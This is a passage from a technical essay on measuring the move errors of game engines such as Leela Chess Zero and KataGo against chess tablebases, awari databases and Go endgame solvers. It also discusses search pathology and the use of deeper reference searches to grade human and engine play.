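- c sets the weight of U relative to Q. In the version that Sandmann and colleagues ran, it starts at 1.745 and grows slowly with the number of visits.

A move without visits has no average yet, so Leela gives it a provisional score somewhat below the value of the position it is played from. Leela uses the rule only to choose which move to examine next, and finally plays the move with the most visits.

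U shrinks as the search goes on. For a move with a prior of 0.3 and a third of all visits, U is about 0.08 after 400 simulations and 0.04 after 1,600. Each fourfold increase in simulations roughly halves U, while Q does not shrink in this way. Haque concludes that in a long search the value head, through Q, determines which move is chosen.

This can leave a good move with too few visits. Suppose two moves both have a prior of 0.3, and the value head underrates the better one, so that its Q is 0.1 lower than the other's. The rule then gives the better move about 180 of the first 1,600 visits and 390 of the first 6,400. A search four times as large examines only about twice as many positions below the better move, so evidence in its favour accumulates slowly.

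A low prior has a similar effect. A move with a prior of 0.01 and a provisional score 0.5 below the leading move's Q + U gets its first visit only after about 800 simulations. Such delays probably help explain why Leela Chess Zero, according to its own wiki, misses relatively shallow tactics for its level of play.

Haque recorded an extreme case in which Leela's search was slow to find a mate in one, though this did not lead to a wrong move. The position is the longest win in KQRkq, 131 plies from mate. White is in check, with a king on b2, a queen on a8 and a rook on a2, against Black's king on c7 and queen on d2. If White moves the king to a1, Black mates with queen to c1. The search visited king to a1 only twice and did not find the mate until simulation 1,276. Leela was never close to playing the move, which had the lowest prior and the lowest value of the four legal moves.

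### Four misplayed positions

The table lists four positions that the strong network misplayed with at least one of Haque's settings. "Value" is the value head's estimate after the move, for the player who made it. A perfect value head would give 1 to every winning move and 0 to every drawing one.

| Position | Winning move (prior, value) | Drawing move (prior, value) | Decision depth | When search finds the win |
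|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq: White Ka7, Qd3; Black Kc6, Qh1; Black to move | Queen to g1 (0.097, 0.348) | Queen to a1 (0.107, 0.007) | 5 | After a few simulations |
| KPkr: White Kc4, Pc7; Black Ka5, Rb4; White to move | King to d3 (0.284, 0.850) | King to c3 (0.323, 0.914) | 59 | At about 12,000 |
| KQkq: White Kc5, Qg1; Black Ka7, Qa8; White to move | King to b5 (0.073, 0.271) | King to d6 (0.070, 0.283) | 23 | Wrong at 400, right at 800 |
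| KPkp: White Ka3, Pd2; Black Kb1, Pg7; White to move | Pawn to d4 (0.356, 0.105) | King to b3 (0.348, 0.146) | 33 | At about 2,700 |

Queen to g1 and queen to a1 are both checks, but the policy head gives queen to a1 a slightly higher prior, so the raw network plays it and gives up the win. Search corrects this quickly because the value head rates queen to g1 higher by 0.34, while the difference in the exploration term U would be only about 0.03 if each move had one visit after 16 simulations. The value head only has to rank the two moves correctly, and it is still far from accurate here, since it gives 0.35 to a position where Black can force mate in two more moves.

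In the KPkr position, the black rook is giving check and White's pawn is one step from promotion. After king to c3, Black can draw by moving the rook to b6. If White then promotes to a queen, the rook gives check on c6, and capturing it is stalemate. King to d3 avoids this because a rook on c6 would not give check. The value head rated the drawn position after king to c3 at 0.91, higher than the won position after king to d3, and rated king to d5, which also wins, at only 0.39. The average for king to c3 stayed the highest for 6,000 simulations, and Leela switched to king to d3 only at about 12,000.

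One mistaken evaluation can affect several positions. The thesis lists two KPkr positions in which the raw network was right and all three searches were wrong. Both have the white pawn on c7 and the black king on a5. In one, the white king is on d4 and the rook is on b4, so king to c3 leads to the same drawn position. Haque doesn't record which wrong move Leela chose there, but king to c3 seems likely.

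The choice between king to b5 and king to d6 was much closer. Both moves uncover a check from the white queen, and the value head rated the drawing move, king to d6, only 0.013 higher. Leela played king to d6 with 400 simulations. The estimates for positions further down the tree were better, and by 800 simulations they had put king to b5 ahead.

In the KPkp position, pawn to d4 starts a race in which both sides promote on their fifth move. White then has the first check. Two checks drive the black king to d1, and a third, from a1, wins the new black queen on g1, because the king has to step out of the way. Once the queen reaches a1, the value head gives White 0.99. But that position is 15 plies from the start, and the early positions of the line have estimates close to a draw. (A diagram in the thesis swaps the starting values of pawn to d4 and king to b3, but the text and the conference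 paper agree with the table.)

Pawn to d4 overtook the wrong move on Q + U at about 1,500 simulations, and its average value jumped at about 2,200, when the search began to reach the winning positions. It still had fewer total visits than the wrong move, so Leela did not play it until about 2,700. A tester who stopped at 1,600 would have recorded an error, even though the search was already giving more of its new simulations to the right move than to the wrong one.

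### When more search makes the choice worse

The most persistent error that Haque followed is in KQRkq. White has a king on d5, a queen on g1 and a rook on e7, Black has a king on a8 and a queen on f5, and White is in check. Of White's five legal moves, king to d4 and rook to e5 win, while king to c4, c6 or d6 draws. The decision depth is 43.

The raw network chose rook to e5, a winning move, and the value head also rated it highest, so very short searches were right too. After 36 simulations, king to d6, which only draws, had the highest average value, and it still did at 400, 800 and 1,600. At about 1,400 simulations, king to c6, another drawing move, also overtook both winning moves. King to c6 had the most visits from simulation 3,753 to simulation 80,187, after which the search settled on king to d4, the other winning move.

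Haque calls this local pathology. Search pathology, more generally, is when looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. The computer scientist Dana Nau studied it in the early 1980s in programs that use minimax. Minimax can go wrong because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Leela averages its estimates, which reduces this problem but leaves another.

Suppose every estimate below a move contains the same error b, plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The average of n estimates is then off by b, give or take σ/√n. More search reduces the effect of the independent errors but not of the shared one. In KQRkq, White is a rook ahead and usually winning, so a value head that overrates one drawn position may well overrate thousands of similar ones. The first estimate can then be right by luck, and the average can settle on a wrong value as the search grows.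 Haque's data do not test this explanation directly, but comparing the value head's estimates below each of the five moves with the tablebase could.

The search starts to correct the shared error when it reaches positions with exact values, or ones that the value head evaluates correctly, such as those in which a queen has been lost. The rule also shifts visits towards the opponent's best replies, so the average gradually moves closer to a minimax value. Haque, Wei and Müller say that deep search eventually overcame the problem in the three- and four-piece endings they analysed. They describe extended searches for only a few of their positions, though the claim may be true of all of them. In KQRkq, a search of 20 simulations gave a right answer and one of 50,000 gave a wrong one, so a tester who used the longer search to check the shorter would have been misled.

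Search introduces a non-negligible minority of the errors. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions, 17 of them in KPkp, in which all three searches replaced the raw network's correct move with a wrong one. These make up about a fifth of the errors left at 1,600 simulations, counting some colour-swapped duplicates. The KQRkq sample has 27 such positions, about one in nine of its remaining errors. Black is to move in 20 of the 27, although it is the weaker side. For most other errors at 1,600 simulations, the raw network was wrong too.

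### Errors at different decision depths

In Haque's results, the raw network's error rate was highest at decision depths with few positions, even when the depth was small and the position looked easy. This pattern appeared in all six four-piece endings and in KQRkq.

After 400 simulations, the number of positions at a given depth no longer made a difference. In KQkr, errors remained only at high decision depths. One would expect this if a search of that size can usually follow a short win to checkmate, or at least to a position that the value head evaluates well.

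The conference paper presents it as a general result that errors after search occur only at high decision depths, but its chart covers only KQkr. The thesis's appendix has charts for the other endings and reports that some errors remained at shallow depths in KPkq and KQkq. In KQRkq, the error rate after search tended to rise with decision depth, but the relation was not simple. The claim therefore describes KQkr well but is too strong for the whole set of endings.

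A position's difficulty seems to depend on how far the search has to look before the value head's estimates separate the moves. High decision depth alone does not make a position hard. Leela played the 131-ply win correctly with no search and at every search budget. King to b3 had the highest prior and the highest value from the start, and half of the legal moves win. The KPkr position with the stalemate trick has less than half that decision depth, but Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to play it correctly.

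### Whether rare positions are undertrained

The raw network's errors may come from seeing too few examples of rare positions in training. Haque did not count how often any of the tablebase positions occurred in training games, and leaves that count for future work. The thesis's conclusion describes the experiment as a test of "the effect of training sample size", but the sample sizes are numbers of positions in the tablebase.

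The two numbers could differ widely, because Leela trains on games against itself. Positions at a decision depth with a million tablebase positions may hardly ever arise in those games, while a depth with only a few thousand may include positions that occur very often.

Resignation could distort the count further. If a program resigns when its evaluation falls below a threshold, the training games will contain few of the last moves before checkmate. Leela's developers have used resignation in training, and a contributor to the forum thread *How to follow test20 experiment* mentions that they were changing the threshold during an earlier run. The thesis doesn't give a threshold for T60, the run that produced Haque's networks. If T60's games often ended in resignation, the network would have trained on few short mates, which would fit its errors at shallow decision depths. The KQkq position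 with a mate in three could be an example.

Difficulty is another possible reason, as with the drawn positions in KQkr, since fewer moves may preserve the result at rare depths. Error rates at these depths are also noisy because they contain few positions. At KQkr's average raw error rate of 0.25%, a depth with 40 positions would contain 0.1 errors on average, and a single error would raise its rate to 2.5%. Chance alone would leave most such depths with no errors, so it can't easily explain a consistent rise, but it could exaggerate one on a chart.

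Training on more examples would not necessarily correct an error. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the policy head learns to match each move's share of the search visits, and the value head learns to predict the final result of the game. In the KQRkq position above, a search of about 800 simulations, the average for T60, ranks a drawing move first, so training on the position would probably teach the policy head to play the wrong move. If the game then ended in a draw, the value head would learn to predict a draw from a won position.

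Tablebases can correct the value head's training target by replacing the result of a game with the exact value of the position. This would not change the visit counts, which are the policy head's target. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes a program called the rescorer, which processes training data and requires Syzygy files. Haque does not mention whether T60's data went through the rescorer.

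The training-frequency explanation is therefore plausible but untested. Leela's developers publish their training data, so one could count the endgame positions at each decision depth and compare those counts with the raw error rates, again among positions with the same proportion of wrong moves.

### Correct moves that the network overrides

The raw network may find the right move in an earlier layer and still output a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues looked for correct moves inside T82, a Leela transformer with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters, using a method called the logit lens. It switches off the contribution of all layers after a chosen point and reads the resulting move probabilities. Applying it to each layer in turn shows which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there.

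Sandmann and colleagues tested the network on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions from real games with one clearly best line. Without search, it solved 88.6% of them. In many of the puzzles it failed, the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer, but a later layer replaced it. They call these forgotten puzzles. For closer study, they collected 8,648 of them from a larger set and kept only those in which the network gave the player's later correct moves a probability above 50% when it reached them.

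Earlier work by Erik Jenner and colleagues had shown that this network's calculations contain information about moves further along the line, and that this information affects the first move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those experiments to find out whether this look-ahead had failed in the forgotten puzzles:

- They changed a piece in the position, then copied the resulting activations (the numbers that pass between layers) into a run on the original, one square at a time. The destination square of the third move had an unusually large effect on the first move, as it did in solved puzzles.
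- They cut a single link that carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in the same part of the network together.
- They trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the activations. Its accuracy reached 79%, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The network therefore did look ahead, though the measured effects were somewhat weaker than in the puzzles it solved. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, it lost the correct solution only at its last processing step.

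The moves that replaced the solutions were usually safer. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. To test whether a preference for safety was the cause, the researchers adjusted the activations just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the adjustment. On the original 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised the share solved to about 92.4%.

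That is good evidence that something like a safety preference contributes to the errors, since random adjustments did much less, but it is weaker evidence about what the preference consists of. Sandmann and colleagues measured threats and king safety with Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation terms, which are correlated with simpler features such as captures and checks. They found that this correlation explained only part of the effect.

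Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training could have taught the network to make these mistakes. They ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each forgotten puzzle, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the policy head would have learned the solution if the puzzles had appeared in training. They think the positions most likely never appeared, and that the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary positions. This agrees with the training-frequency explanation of Haque's results, although Sandmann and colleagues did not count training positions either.

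In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's chosen move. Search therefore helped quickly, as it did with queen to g1. Leela found the first move of the solution in 54% of these puzzles with 8 nodes, 92% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048. The training search missed the solution in 49 puzzles. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits. The same mechanism delayed king to d3 and pawn to d4 in Haque's endings, where the network was older and the positions had fewer pieces.

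The safety preference probably explains little about those endings. Queen to g1 and queen to a1 are both checks, and so are king to b5 and king to d6. Neither pawn to d4 nor king to b3 is a sacrifice or an attack. A bias towards quiet moves therefore doesn't explain the wrong choice in any of these pairs. In addition, Haque's network was convolutional, while Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on a single transformer, although they found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

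The logit lens could help explain a transformer's errors on tablebase positions by showing how often an earlier layer ranked a correct move first. If this happened often at rare decision depths, the network must have learned to find those moves despite having few training examples, and the question would be why later layers replaced them. A tablebase would allow the test to cover every non-trivial position in an ending, instead of only puzzles selected for a striking solution.

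## The same test in awari and Go

Researchers have graded strong programs against exact values in at least two other games. In awari, two leading programs chose a wrong move on more than one turn in eight. In Go, the strongest open-source program, KataGo, misplayed about a quarter of a set of composed endgames after a small search, and much larger searches did not reliably help.

### Awari

Awari is an African board game with two rows of six pits and four stones in each pit. A player empties one of their own pits and drops the stones one by one into the pits that follow. If the last stone lands in an opponent's pit and brings it to two or three stones, the player captures them. The first player to capture more than 24 of the 48 stones wins.

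In awari, captured stones leave the board, so retrograde analysis works as it does in chess, with one table for each number of stones. Romein and Bal built all the tables up to the starting position (*Awari is Solved*, 2002). They covered 889,063,398,406 positions in 51 hours on 144 processors and found that the game is a draw.

They then graded the eight games that two programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Both programs already had tables for up to 34 stones, and each game stopped once it reached a position in the tables, so the grades cover only moves the programs chose using their own judgment or their opening books. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, though experts had expected nearly optimal play. The published commentary was also unreliable. At one point it criticized a correct move and recommended one that loses a point.

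A wrong move here is one that leads to fewer captures than possible, so it may not change the result. In the annotated games, 60 of the 388 moves were wrong, but only 30 were move errors, 15 by each program. Marvin's lower score therefore came entirely from moves that affected only the margin. The 30 errors are 7.7% of all moves, but this rate isn't comparable with the chess rates, because it includes moves from lost positions and comes from only eight games.

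### Why Go has no tablebases

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. White usually receives a fixed bonus, called komi, which often includes half a point to prevent draws.

Haque and colleagues call chess a converging game, because captures simplify it, and Go a diverging one. A Go position with few stones is normally from the opening. By the endgame, the board is nearly full, with far too many possible arrangements to list.

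Repetition causes another difficulty because some rule sets forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The legal moves then depend on the history of the game, and a position may have no single exact value. Kharma and Schintke (2026) calculated in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* that Black wins by 12 points on an empty 4-by-7 board under this rule, but by all 28 under a simpler one. The largest empty board with a known exact value currently has 30 intersections, while a full-size board has 361.

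### Solving an endgame one region at a time

Late in a Go game, the board often breaks up into regions separated by stones that neither player can capture. A move in one region then doesn't affect the others. Combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics, provides a way to calculate the value of each region and add the values together.

The notation {a | b} describes a region that Black can move to a and White can move to b, with positive scores good for Black. Suppose two regions are left, A = {0 | −2} and B = {0 | {−2 | −3}}, and White is to move. If White plays in A, Black replies in B and the total is −2. If White plays in B, Black can't answer both threats. Black's best reply is in A, White plays in B again, and the total is −3. White should therefore start in B.

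An ordinary search of each region by itself would miss this, because B's advantage appears only when White moves there twice in a row. If the players alternate within B, White's move and Black's reply lead to −2, the same score White gets from A. Müller and Gasser (1996) explain in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* that local searches must allow for consecutive moves by one player, because the opponent may play elsewhere.

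Decomposition search, which Martin Müller developed, uses this idea to solve whole endgames:

1. Find the stones that the opponent can never capture and the territory they enclose.
2. Divide the rest of the board into independent regions.
3. Search each region separately, allowing successive moves by the same player, and calculate its value.
4. Compare the available moves by their incentives. The incentive of a move is the amount by which it improves the value of its region.
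5. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, play a move that has it. Otherwise, use a minimax search to choose among the best candidates.

Step 5 needs the second option because an incentive can be a game rather than a number, and two games may not be comparable.

In an example from Müller's *Decomposition Search* (2000), decomposition search solved an endgame with six regions after examining 48 positions, while an alpha-beta search of the whole board examined 463,941,123. The method also solved an endgame with 29 regions and a solution 62 moves long in 1.1 seconds.

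The theory does not allow repeated positions. Müller and Gasser partly work around this by calculating a region's value twice, first assuming that Black wins every fight over repetition and then that White does. If the two values agree, the answer is exact.

### Testing KataGo

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo's moves with those of an exact solver based on decomposition search. Like Leela, KataGo has a policy head, a value head and a Monte Carlo tree search, and it also predicts the final score. Husna and Müller started with 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so giving up one point loses the game.

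They also used modified versions of the 22 problems, with the same local values but clearer boundaries, so that the solver could prove the regions independent. They got another 126 positions by having the solver play both sides from nine of the modified problems and saving the position after each move. They took another 371 from simplified versions of problem C.11, the one with 29 regions.

In many of these added positions, Black is to move and already losing by half a point. A wrong move there only makes the loss bigger, so Husna and Müller count it as an error, but it would not count as one in the chess tests.

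The strong network has 18 blocks and 384 channels, and the weak one has 6 blocks and 96 channels. KataGo's choices varied between runs, so the researchers ran each test five times. The table gives error rates calculated from the average number of correct moves across the five runs.

| Positions | Number | Weak, raw | Strong, raw | Weak, 100 simulations | Strong, 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
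| Original problems | 22 | 60.0% | 41.8% | 56.4% | 26.4% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 64.5% | 38.2% | 59.1% | 23.6% |
| Solver's games | 126 | 21.6% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 1.7% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 4.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The original and modified problems gave similar results, so the artificial boundaries probably didn't cause KataGo's errors. The added positions were much easier. Many had four to ten winning moves, while most of the problems had only one or two. The added positions also became simpler as the solver's games went on.

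Some of the raw network's errors came from a bias toward captures. In one modified problem, it gave a capture a probability 0.34 higher than that of the only winning move. KataGo also misjudged long corridors (narrow regions open at one end), where several moves have similar but unequal values.

### Two definitions of a best move

In the error rates above, a move counts as correct if it is minimax-optimal, meaning that it preserves the best possible final score. Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo chose a move with the best incentive. Every such move is minimax-optimal, but a move with a smaller incentive may be too.

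In positions from the solver's games that had a single best incentive, the strong network with 100 simulations found a minimax-optimal move 97.6% of the time, but a move with that incentive only 85.0% of the time. In the simplified C.11 positions, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. Husna and Müller suggest, perhaps rightly, that KataGo looks for any winning move and has not learned the small differences between winning moves. The gap does not consist of errors in the chess sense, because choosing the smaller incentive in these cases, like choosing a slower mate, does not change the result against perfect play.

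Defining errors by points lost can also make an engine look worse than it is. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo to measure the points lost by each move in complete games. By that measure, AI players appeared to make over four times as many errors as human professionals, partly because engines that are ahead give up points to secure the win.

### Matches against the solver

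To see whether KataGo could finish a won endgame, Husna and Müller had it play against the solver from 120 positions in the solver's games. White wins all of them by half a point with perfect play. As White, the solver won all 120 games, while KataGo with the strong network won 109 and lost 11. The paper gives KataGo's budget as 500 simulations per move, but the thesis behind it, *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), gives 100. KataGo won all 333 games from the simplified C.11 positions.

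KataGo lost 9.2% of the 120 games, although it erred in only 1.7% of single positions with 100 simulations. A difference like this is to be expected because White has to make several correct decisions to win a game. But the 120 positions come from only nine starting problems, and a game that begins early in one of the solver's lines may pass through positions where other games begin. One difficult decision could therefore account for several of the 11 losses.

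### A winning move that search never finds

In the original version of problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. The strong network's policy head gave K1 a probability of 10% and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Husna and Müller extended the search to more than 200,000 simulations, but KataGo never chose K1. It switched between the three losing moves, and after 25,600 simulations almost all further visits went to one of them, F11, despite its low prior.

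The estimated win rates of the moves stayed at around 30% to 34%. A perfect evaluation would give 100% after K1 and 0% after the others. On Leela's scale from −1 to +1, the range from 30% to 34% is only 0.08 wide, so the values gave the search little basis for preferring K1.

The cause is probably similar to that of Leela's most persistent errors, but harder to correct. Leela's search eventually reached positions that the value head could evaluate well. In C.3 the players are fighting over half a point, and the difference may not be clear until they have played out most of the regions. KataGo also searches the whole board, so it has to consider many orders of the same local moves. The solver avoids this by analysing each region once.

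Sums of independent games may also be hard for such networks to learn. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes an AlphaZero-style program that struggled with Nim, in which players take tokens from separate heaps. Nim's winning strategy depends on parity, which neural networks have difficulty learning. Go endgames have a different structure, so this is only suggestive evidence about Go.

A longer search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it did in KQRkq. In the modified C.11, KataGo began choosing a winning move, P9, at about 1,600 simulations, but switched to a losing move, C5, in deeper searches. It gave high win rates to both winning and losing moves in this position.

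### How much search helps in chess and in Go

With the strong network, 100 simulations removed 37% of KataGo's errors in the original problems, 38% in the modified ones and 69% in the solver's games. In chess, 400 simulations removed over 95% of Leela's errors, both in the four-piece endings and in KQRkq.

The smaller budget doesn't explain the whole difference. Husna and Müller doubled KataGo's budget ten times, to 102,400 simulations, and the strong network's results first improved and then got worse. With the weak network, accuracy on the original and modified problems rose only to about 60%. Each problem is worth 4.5 percentage points in a set of 22, so chance could explain some of the strong network's decline, but the results show no sign of the steady improvement seen in chess.

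The choice of positions probably matters more. Most of Haque's chess positions were easy, while Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems are deliberately difficult. Husna reports that Berlekamp used a position of this kind to beat one of Japan's champions, first with one colour and then with the other. A fairer comparison would use chess positions of similar difficulty, such as the KPkr position that took Leela about 12,000 simulations. The results show only that a great deal of search fails in some Go endgames, not that search is generally less useful in Go.

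### From composed problems to ordinary play

One misplayed problem proves that KataGo's endgame play is imperfect, and KataGo made the mistake without an opponent setting a trap for it, unlike in the adversarial attacks that have beaten it. But we can't infer from 22 difficult problems how often KataGo errs in ordinary games. In most games the margin isn't half a point when a choice like K1 arises, and losing a point often doesn't change who wins.

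Müller asked whether such endgames are "really Go". He considered the local situations and their values realistic, but noted that the problems have completely safe territories, fully independent regions and almost no fights over repetition. In a real game, players often have to count points while some groups are still in danger. Frejlak adds in *Combinatorial Game Theory Meets Deep Learning* that exact analysis works only for small, tightly bounded regions, while real games often have large, open ones. KataGo might do worse in those positions because they are more complicated, or better because they resemble its training games.

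Life-and-death problems could extend the test to fighting. In these problems, one player tries to save a group of stones and the other tries to capture it. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyse 83 problems that their solver proved, out of 106 from a well-known book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. For one problem, the book gives only one correct first move, but the solver found another. Grading KataGo by the book's answers could therefore count a correct move as an error.

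## Using deeper search where no tablebase exists

Most positions in a chess game have far more than seven pieces. To look for errors in these positions, researchers compare an engine's moves with those of a deeper or stronger reference search. This method can find most of the errors that a quick search makes, but it misses any error that the reference search also makes, and it sometimes counts a correct move as an error.

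### Grading a move without its exact value

A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Give the engine a position and a small search budget, and record its move.
2. Run the reference search on the same position, and record its best move and score.
3. If the two moves differ, run the reference search on the position after the engine's move. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* suggests searching one ply less here, so that both scores look equally far ahead.
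4. Record a suspected error if the engine's move scores lower by more than some threshold.

A simpler version stops after step 2 and treats every difference between the moves as a suspected error.

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) used a similar design to compare professional players with a program of about their strength. The dataset contained more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 tournament games. In each position, Stockfish 8 chose a move at depth 12, where the paper estimates its strength at roughly 2700 Elo. Stockfish 8 at depth 21, roughly 3150 Elo, then graded both that move and the player's. The two moves received the same grade in 60% of cases. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) later graded over 80,000 professional moves with Stockfish 14 at depth 24.

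These grades are differences in score, not in exact value. In an example from the 2020 paper, White's advantage is 0.95 pawns after Black's best move and 1.14 after the move Black played, so Black's move loses 0.19 pawns. But if both moves draw, or both lose, the move played is not a move error.

### Ranking the world champions

The best-known use of a reference search is a ranking of world champions. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) analysed more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches with a modified version of the chess program Crafty, which searched 12 plies deep. For each of fourteen champions, they averaged the gap between Crafty's score for the move played and its score for its own best move. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the smallest average gap. He also tended to play simple positions, and when Guid and Bratko adjusted for this, Vladimir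 Kramnik came first.

Many readers objected that Crafty, rated about 2620, was weaker than the players it was grading, and that a 12-ply search was too shallow. The computer scientist Søren Riis argued in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006) that the ranking measured how closely each champion played like Crafty. By this method, Crafty would rank first, and much stronger programs would rank lower because they played less like it. His example was Garry Kasparov's bishop move to h6 against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001. Riis considered the move crushing and perhaps the only winning one, but Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not rank it among its 20 best moves.

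Guid and Bratko replied with a simple model. Suppose each position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the computer finds it with probability q. Both spread their mistakes evenly over the inferior moves, and their mistakes are independent. The computer then credits the player with the best move in a share

p′ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n

of positions. The first term covers positions where both are right, and the second those where both choose the same wrong move. With n = 10 and a computer that is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time receive 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The numbers are wrong but the order is right. The order stays right as long as q is greater than 1/(n + 1), which only requires the computer to do better than a random choice.

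The model addresses the objection about strength but assumes that the one about style does not apply. A player who copied the computer's choices would be right 70% of the time but score 100%, ahead of the player who is right 90% of the time. The objection about style therefore depends on whether any champion shared enough of Crafty's mistakes to gain from this.

Two later studies tested this by changing the depth and the program. Guid, Pérez and Bratko (2008), in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?*, ran Crafty at depths from 2 to 12. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz, whose scores stood out from the rest, kept the same ranks at every depth. Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, then found the same order for these three with Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, all stronger than Crafty. Capablanca's result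 is therefore unlikely to come from his play being especially similar to Crafty's. Rankings were less stable among players with similar scores. Crafty placed Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, but Rybka 3 placed Kasparov ahead. Bobby Fischer also did considerably better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, went further and estimated a player's strength from the moves alone. Moves provide a larger sample than game results, since a professional who plays 50 games in a year may make about 1,500 important decisions in them. Their formulas describe a player by two numbers, called sensitivity and consistency, which they fitted to large sets of tournament games. According to *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (2011), they had Rybka 3 score up to 50 moves in each position at depth 13, so the model could account for the moves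 a player rejected.

Regan and Haworth wanted a reference so far ahead of the best humans that it could serve as a "relatively omniscient" guide. The computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot made a similar assumption when he used Stockfish on a supercomputer to grade 26,000 games by world champions. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes the assumption as being that the engine's moves are almost perfect. This seems reasonable for ranking people, but it doesn't help measure Stockfish's own errors, because it assumes there are hardly any.

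### Why an error rate needs a better judge than a ranking

An inaccurate judge can still rank players correctly, because its mistakes lower everyone's score in roughly the same way, but it can't measure their error rates accurately. In Guid and Bratko's model, the player who is wrong 10% of the time appears to be wrong 36.7% of the time.

The distortion is worst when the engine being tested is more accurate than the reference. If the engine is wrong in 0.1% of positions and the reference in 1%, the formula gives an apparent error rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and nearly all the suspected errors are mistakes by the reference.

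The measured losses also depend on the program and the depth. For one position from a 1914 game between Lasker and Capablanca, Guid and Bratko show 12-ply scores from ten program versions, ranging from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns. Average losses tend to fall at first as the reference searches deeper and chooses better moves. They can rise again at greater depths because scores in won positions tend to grow with depth, which makes the same inferior move look like a larger error. Guid and Bratko therefore recommend a fixed depth for all positions.

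### Hidden errors and false errors

A hidden error is a wrong move that the reference search does not flag. A false error is a correct move that the reference search marks as wrong. Both happen because the reference search is itself sometimes wrong.

Suppose a tester counts every difference between the two moves as a suspected error. An error can then stay hidden only if both searches choose the same wrong move. The number of hidden errors can't exceed the number of positions in which the reference errs, so

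hidden share ≤ (errors by the reference) ÷ (errors by the engine).

This rule produces many false errors. If nineteen of twenty moves win, two perfect players may choose different moves nearly every time. A threshold removes many of these harmless differences but breaks the guarantee, because the reference may choose a winning move and still score the engine's drawing move almost as high.

### Calibrating the method with tablebase results

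Tablebases can show how well a reference search would do in endings where the right answers are known. The table uses Haque's error counts for the strong Leela network, treating the search with 400 simulations as the engine under test and the search with 1,600 as the reference. The last column gives the error count at 1,600 simulations as a percentage of the count at 400. These percentages are upper limits on the share of errors the reference search would miss, calculated from published totals and not measured directly.

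| Ending | Errors at 400 | Errors at 1,600 | Largest possible hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| KQkr | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| KPkp | 423 | 52 | 12% |
| KPkq | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| KPkr | 196 | 26 | 13% |
| All four-piece | 714 | 89 | 12% |
| KQRkq (sample) | about 712 | about 231 | 32% |

In the four-piece endings, the reference would miss at most 89 of the 714 errors, or about 12%. In KQRkq, it could miss almost a third. A reference of only 800 simulations could miss many more, up to 35% in the four-piece endings and 60% in KQRkq.

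The true shares are lower if the 1,600-simulation search sometimes errs where the 400-simulation search was right, or if the two choose different wrong moves. They are probably not much lower, because Haque reports that when a deeper search was wrong, the smaller searches were usually wrong too. If the searches also tended to choose the same wrong move, more than half of the 89 errors would go undetected.

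The deeper search, used as the reference, would also make some correct moves look like errors. At most 89 of these false errors could come from the reference's own wrong moves in the four-piece endings, and the number is probably less than half that, because most of its errors overlap with those of the smaller search. Haque doesn't record how often two search budgets led to different but equally good moves, so the number of false errors from such disagreements is unknown.

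Giving the reference a larger search budget lowers the limit, but how fast depends on the ending. If errors fall as N^(−a), where N is the number of simulations, a reference with k times the engine's budget could miss at most a share k^(−a) of the engine's errors. With the values of a estimated earlier from Haque's data, lowering this limit to 5% would take about 7 times the engine's budget with four pieces and about 40 times in KQRkq. Both figures depend on the trend holding beyond the range Haque tested. A few positions would need far more, such as the one that Leela misjudged until simulation 80,187.

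The method works best on weak play. The raw network made 47,581 errors with four pieces, and a 1,600-simulation reference could miss at most 0.2% of them. But a tester measuring the errors of the strongest available search has no stronger search to use as the reference.

### Why a different kind of engine helps

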